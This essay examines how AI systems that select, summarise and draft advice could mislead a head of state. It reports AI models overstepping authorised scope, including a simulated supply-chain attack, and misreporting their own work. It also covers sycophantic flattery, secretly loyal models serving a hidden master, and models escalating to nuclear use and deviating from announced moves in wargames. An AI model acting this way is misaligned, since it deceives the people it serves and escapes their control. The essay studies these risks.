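The US military's Maven Smart System searches data from satellites, drones, data brokers and social media to pick out people and objects of interest, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. AI was already helping to select information by 2024, when a CIA system could alert off-duty analysts to events worth coming in for (Fortune, 2024). The alerts couldn't include what had happened, because that was classified.

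Automated collection misses whatever leaves no digital trace, such as a general telling his brother over dinner that he won't fight. A diplomat or spy who knows the general's family might hear about it. Officials in the capital can't tell that they're missing anything, because nothing in their files points to it.

A selection of reports can mislead a ruler even when every report is true. Suppose an intelligence service has 100 accurate reports about a neighbouring country, of which 40 favour a strike and 60 favour waiting. An AI system picks ten for a brief, and seven of them favour a strike. A ruler who takes the brief as a fair sample will think that 70 percent of the evidence favours a strike, when only 40 percent does. Tracing each item to its source won't reveal the error, because each item is accurate.

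The system in this example picks 7 of the 40 reports that favour a strike and 3 of the 60 that favour waiting, so a report that favours a strike is 3.5 times as likely to be picked. A rule that looks harmless, such as ranking reports by urgency, could have this effect, because it would place reports of troop movements above reports of a quiet harvest.

One such brief proves little, because a system that chose ten reports at random would pick seven or more favouring a strike about once in 22 briefs. Three in a row, each from a similar set of reports, would happen by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But the ruler can't do this calculation, because he doesn't know that 40 of the 100 reports favoured a strike. An aide could roughly estimate that share by reading ten of the 90 omitted reports, chosen at random. About six would favour waiting, compared with three in the brief.

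The same bias can build up gradually. Suppose collection, selection and summarising are each 1.5 times as likely to keep material that favours a strike as material that doesn't. If 40 percent of the original material favours a strike, the share rises to 50 percent after collection, 60 percent after selection and 69 percent after summarising. Someone who checked any one stage would find only a mild bias. These biases are less likely to cancel out when one model handles every stage.

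Many AI systems select documents through retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the language model the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Niu argues that this can make dissenting material invisible without anyone censoring it. If an official asks for signs that a neighbour is preparing for war, a report about troop trains will probably rank high. A report that the same army has sent its conscripts home for the harvest may rank too low to be seen, although it is just as relevant.

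The timing of a report also matters. Niu points out that if the Tang eunuchs held back news of a famine until the emperor had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision.

In the war with Iran, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, according to Air Force Times, which cites The Washington Post. One target turned out to be a school. CNN's sources said the military had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school, in which case the fact never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the school, which would mean someone had collected the fact but it was lost in selection. It's unclear whether AI contributed to the error. People looking into the strike asked whether a human had verified the target, and were still waiting for an official explanation.

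### Summaries and drafts

A summary can change what a reader believes without containing a false sentence. Suppose an analyst writes that a source reports missiles at the border, but that the source has been wrong before and satellite images from the same week show nothing unusual. A summary that mentions only the source's report is accurate, but it omits the reasons to doubt the report. Even if a summary includes the satellite images, the order can affect how the reader weighs the evidence. "Satellites show nothing, but a source reports missiles" sounds more alarming than the same statements in reverse order.

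Human summaries have the same problem, as the softened reports from J. Prefecture showed. A ruler therefore needs to know whether an AI summary is more slanted than the one his staff would have written, and in which direction. A government could measure the slant by giving some analysts the full files and others only the summaries. If the analysts who read the summaries recommend strikes more often, the summaries are slanted toward strikes, even if every sentence is accurate.

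The analyst who wrote the original report could most easily notice the change, but may never see the summary. An experienced reader might also sense that something is missing, but Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI may discourage analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions.

Niu's main example of the power of drafting comes from the Ming dynasty. The Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was far too much for one man, so the court came to rely on grand secretaries, who read incoming documents and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write his own answer. According to the official Ming history, which Niu quotes, "whatever the Cabinet [the grand secretaries] proposes, the Emperor approves".

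Niu calls the underlying problem a "verification gap". Approving a polished draft takes a moment, but checking it means going back to the records and redoing much of the work. If a check takes three hours and one draft in 100 contains a serious error, the ruler's office must spend 300 hours, on average, to find each error. If the drafts improve and only one in 1,000 contains a serious error, that rises to 3,000 hours. The office will sensibly check less, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

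The risk of blame also pushes officials to follow AI systems. Niu points out that an official who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong takes full responsibility, while one who follows it can blame the system.

The Ming quotation doesn't establish that emperors who approved every draft had lost control to their secretaries, because the secretaries may have learned to propose what the emperor wanted. The same ambiguity arises when a minister accepts nearly all of an AI system's drafts. Niu also chose the Qin, Tang and Ming cases because each illustrates one mechanism clearly, so they show how control can move to whoever routes and drafts documents, but not how often this happens.

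Niu's modern example of the verification gap is the American lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. They had a reason to check because the brief argued against their client. A memo to a ruler often has no opponent to check it, especially if the ruler asked for it in secret.

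### Options and results

The same AI system may help find targets and compare plans for attacking them. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes on Iran. A simulation can favour an option through its assumptions, such as how quickly the enemy repairs its runways. It can also leave out an option, such as talks, if nobody asks for it. A diplomat in the room would probably notice that talks were missing, but might not notice a bad assumption about runways.

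Hours before the strikes, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson writes that Claude was so embedded in the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. So a president can ban an AI system and still, for some time, receive work that depends on it.

After a decision, someone has to find out whether it worked. The Pentagon uses AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), and it's unclear how anyone checks their accuracy. The same article says the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after the research group GPTZero found false claims and AI-generated errors in its case studies. GPTZero could check that report because KPMG had published it, but few outsiders can check a secret assessment of an air campaign.

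Australia's Robodebt scheme, another of Niu's examples, shows how bad results can fail to reach a government even when thousands of people experience them. An automated system told welfare recipients that they owed money, and they had to prove it wrong. Niu argues that this shielded the cabinet from the policy's effects, because poor people found the debts almost impossible to challenge. The software was much simpler than modern AI and mostly averaged people's incomes. But a government using a more capable system could also miss bad results if it takes a lack of successful complaints as proof that the system works.

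Some decisions destroy the evidence that would show whether they were right. A boarding party would have discovered what the Chinese ship was carrying. Sinking the ship would have destroyed that evidence, and the military might have recorded a success even if it had been wrong about the cargo.

### What public records of AI failures can show

Niu suspects that efficient governments often deal with AI failures internally, so few become public. To test this, he compared ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. He counted a failure as visible if it appeared in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news stories and other public sources. He used a United Nations index of online public services to measure how digital each government was.

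When a country's score rose by 0.1, the chance that the database recorded any AI incident there the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise. If there were no real link, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero between 5 and 10 percent of the time. A different statistical method gave a somewhat clearer result, but it could use only six countries because the other four had incidents either every year or never. Niu found no clear link between online services and the number of incidents per person. His main analysis has 80 observations, one per country and year, but the United Nations publishes the index only every two years, so they contain less information than 80 separate measurements would.

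Digital governments may make fewer mistakes, or fix them before anyone gets hurt. Niu accepts that his data can't rule this out, so even a precise estimate would not show that these governments hide failures. The database counts only failures that became public. It can't show how many failures happened, how many of them officials concealed, or whether any leader lost control of a decision. The index is also a poor measure of AI advice, because a country can have good online tax forms while its prime minister's staff write every memo without AI.

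A count of public failures can miss cases like the Chinese ship. The public did not know that officials had called off the boarding until four people talked to CNN months later, so a database built from news stories could not have included the case before then.

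## Why an AI adviser's goals may differ from the ruler's

An adviser that draws up the ruler's list of options does him little harm if its goals match his. Aghion and Tirole's model takes this congruence, α, as given. For an AI adviser, α depends on how people built the system. Training may have rewarded it for pleasing whoever asks, or left it with a goal that nobody intended. Its developer may have given it opinions, or someone may have secretly made it serve another person. The evidence is stronger for some of these possibilities than for others, and some would be much harder for a ruler to notice.

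### Training that rewards approval

Training an AI on people's ratings encourages sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, cites an account of the withdrawal and of a training signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

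AI models still tend to adjust their answers to suit the user. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models by comparing how far each agreed with a claim when the user's wording favoured it and when the wording opposed it. The content stayed the same, so any change in the answer came from the wording. The models shifted further towards the user's view when he sounded more committed to it. A ruler would therefore get the least independent advice on the questions where he already feels certain.

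Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately but sometimes backfired. When they were told instead to consider what the answer would be if the question had assumed the opposite, the sycophancy nearly disappeared, and they still responded to real evidence. A ruler who wants to reduce this kind of divergence may therefore be able to do so fairly easily.

Flattery can also mean approving of what someone has already done. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Across 11 models, the difference was about 50 percent. However, the people in that comparison had nothing to fear from the user. A dictator's ministers have reason to fear him, so they might be no more candid than a chatbot if he asks whether he was right to dismiss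 a general.

To the ruler, an AI adviser's sycophancy looks like agreement. It would be easier to spot in a cabinet, where a minister who favours a blockade and one who opposes it could both cite supporting advice from the same system.

### The developer's choices

Developers can put their views into a model through training or through a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. Developers can change these instructions in minutes without retraining the model.

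In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions, including by telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed the instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. So xAI had accidentally encouraged sycophancy, which caused some of the damage.

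Users of the next version, Grok 4, soon noticed that it searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering some contested political questions. xAI explained that when the model was asked for its opinion, it looked for what the company or Musk might have said so that it could match them. The company then changed the model's instructions again. An owner's views can apparently influence a model's answers even if nobody tells the model to promote them.

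When a chatbot praised Hitler, everyone could see that something was wrong. A ruler would be much less likely to notice if a model began giving slightly more favorable assessments of a tax its developer supported, because the chat window would look the same as before.

After reports that Trump had consulted Grok, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to the White House to request a closed-door briefing on vendor contracts, record-keeping and past incidents involving chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* lists the political or personal agendas of chatbot makers among the current worries. The concern is reasonable, but the letter is not evidence that Grok's answers served Musk.

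About two weeks after Grok's posts about Hitler, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. More than 30 civic groups argued in February 2026 that Grok's record was incompatible with the administration's requirements. FedScoop reports that agencies including the Treasury and the health department use Grok anyway.

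Such rules give a buyer some reason to examine what the developer has built into the model. But the government also decides what counts as neutral, so it may end up with a model that reflects its own opinions. That could easily make the advice worse, because although a ruler benefits from an adviser that shares his aims, one that shares his beliefs can't point out where they are wrong.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was mainly about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials also raised concerns about Claude's values. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC in March that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into Claude through its "constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic trains it to follow.

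A ruler knows when an AI company forbids some uses of its model or when the model refuses a request, and he can look for another supplier. But he may never find out if the model's values affect which options it recommends.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system would appear to serve the government that uses it while working for someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, is mostly about the danger that such systems could help a small group seize power by force. It also points out that they could give the group's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. A head of state could easily be one of those opponents.

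Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the most likely person to arrange this. It also considers government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. The risk from foreign adversaries matters to any government that buys its models from abroad.

Forethought concedes that in 2025 doing this to a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. Forethought expects both obstacles to weaken. If AI systems take over most of the work of building new models, an executive will need fewer human colleagues who might object or tell others. One compromised generation of models could also pass its loyalty on to the next.

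Better AI should also help people find hidden loyalties, so the person hiding them may not succeed. Forethought replies that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data. This seems plausible if the company is far ahead of its rivals, but much less so if several companies are about equally advanced and can test each other's systems.

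No public evidence shows that any government has had an AI adviser that secretly served someone else, and most of the argument is a forecast. If a ruler did have one, he could learn little about its loyalty from its record, because it could serve him well for years and work against his aims only in the few decisions that affected its real master.

### Goals that nobody chose

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.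 The original Wall Street Journal report did not name these evaluations.

Training that rewards finishing a task may have taught the model to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get past. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, so this explanation is a guess.

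More detailed results are available for GPT-6 Astra, the model underlying it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. The model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that this sometimes happened even when the instructions prohibited anything not listed. In some runs, the model's reasoning described an action as out of scope and then excused it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

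AI agents have also attacked real systems, but their inaccurate reporting may matter more in an adviser. Suppose a ruler asks for a summary of every embassy report on a neighbouring country, and the system can't open a third of the files. A system trained to finish tasks might summarise the rest and claim to have covered them all, and the ruler would think it unusually thorough. The published results come mostly from computer work, and nobody has measured how often this would happen with political memos.

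### What models recommend in a crisis

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 directly what a country should do in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country believes that an old border treaty is unfair, and the model must recommend either accepting the treaty or sending troops to occupy the disputed area. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions.

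The models differed most on escalation, the only subject where the differences were statistically significant. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much more cautious. The advice also depended on which country was being advised. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, India or Russia.

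The list of options also affected what the models chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro, like some other models, often chose force when it had two options, but it mostly chose to threaten force when that was added as a third. Whoever writes the options can therefore steer the AI adviser as well as the ruler.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models over a whole crisis instead of on a single question. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended action. It then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

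| Share of a model's games in which it reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row slightly overstates how often models used nuclear weapons. It includes models that threatened cities without firing anything, because that threat ranks above a tactical strike on Payne's scale. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from a rule that sometimes made a move more extreme by accident. The model had chosen lesser, though still drastic, nuclear actions.

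GPT-5.2 also changed the most between scenarios, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but in 70 percent of cases at the middle level of escalation, it went further than it had announced. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

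### Errors and artefacts

A sceptic can explain much of this without supposing that the models have goals of their own. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game. Payne told the models in one scenario that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in others that they would lose their allies if they backed down. A player who wanted to win had little reason to concede anything, so the absence of concessions may be due more to the game than to the models.

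The deadline result has a similar weakness. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, and some of those scenarios threatened the state's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The models also played the role of leaders who wanted to win, rather than advisers to those leaders.

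Models may also escalate conflicts because of their training data. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that research on international relations focuses more on how countries escalate conflicts than on how they de-escalate them, and that models trained on this research may have learned the same emphasis. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing, as the paper notes.

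The best evidence on whether the results are artefacts comes from a newer benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It gave eight models 9,514 prompts based on 151 scenarios, and repeated every prompt five times with the options in random order. In crises, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The share that recommended actual use stayed below 2 percent for every model.

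The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 42 percent of the prompts, DeepSeek made a nuclear recommendation in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

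The newer results make the bias between countries look weaker. In 2025 the models tended to recommend more force to the United States than to Russia or China. In the 2026 benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations (about 10 percent) and North Korea the most (31 percent). The two tests used different questions and models, so this isn't a straightforward reversal, but it counts against a fixed preference for or against particular countries. Some of the gaps may also be good advice. For example, a quarter of the responses for China that the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

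### What survives the objections

Sensitivity to wording makes it harder to tell from a test of nuclear strategy what a model would recommend. It does not weaken the evidence of sycophancy, because Bhalla and Gligorić's test uses changes in the model's answer to measure directly how far it adjusts to suit the user.

The AISI results still show that the model broke its instructions, which applied inside the simulation too. But the institute accepts that the model may have behaved differently because it could tell that it was in a simulation, so 29.2 percent is a poor estimate of what would happen in real work.

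Jensen and colleagues also found that models differ on escalation. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, 27 differed significantly, despite the variation between runs. A government that picks GLM over ERNIE will probably see more nuclear threats among its options, whether or not that tendency counts as a goal. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of escalation by at most about 8 percentage points, so the choice of model can matter more than such wording.

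A model that answers the same question inconsistently can still steer a ruler if his staff choose which answers he sees. Suppose a model answers a particular question by recommending a nuclear threat one time in five. An aide who wants that answer and asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once. If the aide passes on only that answer, the ruler sees one well-argued recommendation and none of the others.

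In the 2026 benchmark's most consistent result, each of the eight models advised countries without nuclear weapons against trying to get them at least 99 percent of the time. All five answers to a prompt agreed in 99 percent of cases, and the advice did not differ significantly between countries. The researchers had no answers from human experts to compare this with, and it may usually be good advice. But a ruler whose aims would be better served by a bomb would get the wrong recommendation from all eight models. If he used a second model to check the first, he would probably take its agreement as confirmation.

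## How far people follow AI advice

A ruler can ignore an AI adviser whose goals differ from his, so the harm it does depends on how often he follows its advice. Researchers have measured how far people follow AI when it argues about politics, recommends investments, comments on their quarrels or identifies aircraft, though hardly any of the participants resembled a ruler. AI often changed their opinions and choices within minutes, but the effect varied a lot with the task.

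### Arguing against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders who were well paid to win. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something non-political. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with the control group.

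| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the issues, and the best debater won £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two studies reliably beat the AI's average.

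The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and persuaders who made more claims changed people's opinions more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

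The AI also persuaded people to give more money, though the amounts were small. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, usually ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

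### What makes AI persuasive

In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes some models more persuasive than others. They had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral appeals and personal stories worked less well. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent and made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

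Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. This counts somewhat against the worry that an adviser could steer a ruler much better after studying him. But the models had at most the participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. Nobody has tested a system with far more information, such as one that had processed years of a ruler's memos.

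Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16 percent in the average condition.

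The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because models told to invent facts stated more falsehoods but were no more persuasive. An adviser that stuck to the truth might therefore persuade a ruler nearly as well, as long as it had enough true facts to support its side.

### Advice with a hidden slant

The models in those experiments openly argued for one side, but an adviser can also slant its help without stating a position. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested this with liberal, conservative and neutral chatbots. Participants used them for tasks involving their own opinions and decisions, and didn't know about the slant. The paper found that the biased chatbots could influence what people decided.

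It is often hard to tell whether someone who changes a political opinion has been misled, because the new opinion may be better. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. By the working test, nearly 30 people in 100 lost control of the choice, since they would have chosen the better fund without the chatbot.

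With these figures, consulting the chatbot improves a person's choices on average only if it promotes the better fund more than about 60 percent of the time. That threshold would differ for other decisions. If most people already choose well, for example, good advice can add little, while bad advice can do a lot of damage.

Some participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice, but the chatbot still influenced them just as much on average. This is a problem for the economic models in which a suspicious ruler discounts advice when he knows the adviser's bias. However, the funds were virtual, and a finance minister choosing where to put the national reserves would presumably think harder.

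Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did. The chatbot's advantage may not hold for every kind of advice. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions, meaning that people favoured human advice over AI's.

### What flattery does to users

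*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and people who used a less flattering one. The flattered users were less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A leader who asked such a model about a dispute with a neighbouring country might likewise hear little about the neighbour's view, though the experiments did not involve disputes between states.

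The evidence is more reassuring for other kinds of decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial inclinations, which most of the surveyed experts had not predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but the useful information in the advice generally outweighed the flattery. Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic advice.

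The two studies may differ on whether people like flattery because only one of them covered the users' own behaviour. Someone in a quarrel wants to hear that he was right, but he has less pride at stake when choosing between two savings plans. If so, a mildly sycophantic AI adviser could still improve a ruler's decision about grain imports, but it would be more dangerous when he asked whether he had been right to start a war.

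*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could undermine the user's own judgement or actions. Severe forms appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them or that they were extraordinary. In others, it passed firm moral judgement on people who weren't there, or wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged.

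Conversations like these became more common over time, and users rated them more highly than other conversations. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that what users like in the short term may conflict with what keeps them in charge of their lives. The figures measure only potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did.

The low rate is only partly reassuring about rulers. At that rate, a leader who had ten ordinary conversations a day would have at most three or four severe ones a year, but a leader's conversations would not be ordinary. A chatbot is usually wrong to agree with a private citizen who says he is a great man surrounded by plotters. A president may really be surrounded by plotters, so it is much harder for him or anyone else to recognise the chatbot's agreement as flattery.

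### Soldiers and wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in security matters. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

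People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after getting its advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to question it.

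The curve measures how often people changed their answers, and some of those changes were from wrong to right. It therefore shows who deferred to the AI most, but not how many mistakes their deference caused.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

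Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they couldn't test this directly. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, three years after the others, when many more people had used AI. They were better at the task too, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice. The comparison group identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment should remove some of this problem, but probably not all of it.

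In both groups, the AI was right and the participant kept the original answer in about 45 percent of all these trials. Kahn and colleagues count these cases as distrust of algorithms, which probably overstates the distrust. The number of trials is almost exactly what we would expect if it included every AI recommendation in the easier rounds, so many of these participants had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

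The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools as well, including in medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In a government, accountability will encourage officials to check the AI's advice only if they can't blame the system for mistakes.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Of the participants in studies of AI and decision-making, these officers are the most similar to a ruler's own advisers. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), reported that service members' trust depended on a system's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulation. These service members were generally doubtful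 about fighting alongside AI in a war with a comparably strong enemy. However, trust reported in a survey is a poor guide to how an officer would act on an AI recommendation when a general is waiting for an answer.

### From volunteers to rulers

None of these experiments tested a head of government or a minister. Two studies involved legislators, but neither tested whether they follow AI advice. In 2020 Cornell researchers sent state legislators advocacy emails written by AI to find out whether AI could distort politicians' understanding of their constituents, as described in The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* gave legislators expert research on what policies would cost, with no AI involved. The legislators' beliefs had been inaccurate and biased despite their political experience, but they were willing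 to learn, and the research made their beliefs more accurate. A slanted adviser could presumably exploit the same willingness.

The experiments suggest that practice at resisting persuasion may not help rulers very much, though they have had more of it than most people because lobbyists and ministers try to influence them every day. Knowing about the bank's interest did not protect people choosing a fund. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among people who knew less (7.0 points). The participants were all members of the public, however, and a president may know far more about his own policies than any of them.

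A ruler's staff are probably a better protection. The participants faced a stream of claims alone, with a few minutes to respond. A ruler can send the claims to a ministry and wait for a reply. The officials there may know about evidence the AI left out, unless they rely on the same system.

A ruler also has more at stake than someone with a £1 bonus. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about using algorithms as the stakes rise. But important decisions are often hurried and unclear, which makes people less cautious about using them. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they saw less of the aircraft.

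A ruler who is used to agreement may take a flattering answer as confirmation. But given Conlon and Schwardmann's results, even a fairly sycophantic model might move him further from his first idea than frightened ministers would, though the experiment did not compare AI with advisers like these.

A ruler may receive AI advice only in memos. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so a memo should influence him less than a conversation would. But his aides may have talked with the AI themselves. An aide whom the AI has convinced will present its case as his own opinion, to a ruler who has trusted him for years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. If it doesn't, the AI could influence a ruler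 more by persuading his aides than by talking to him.

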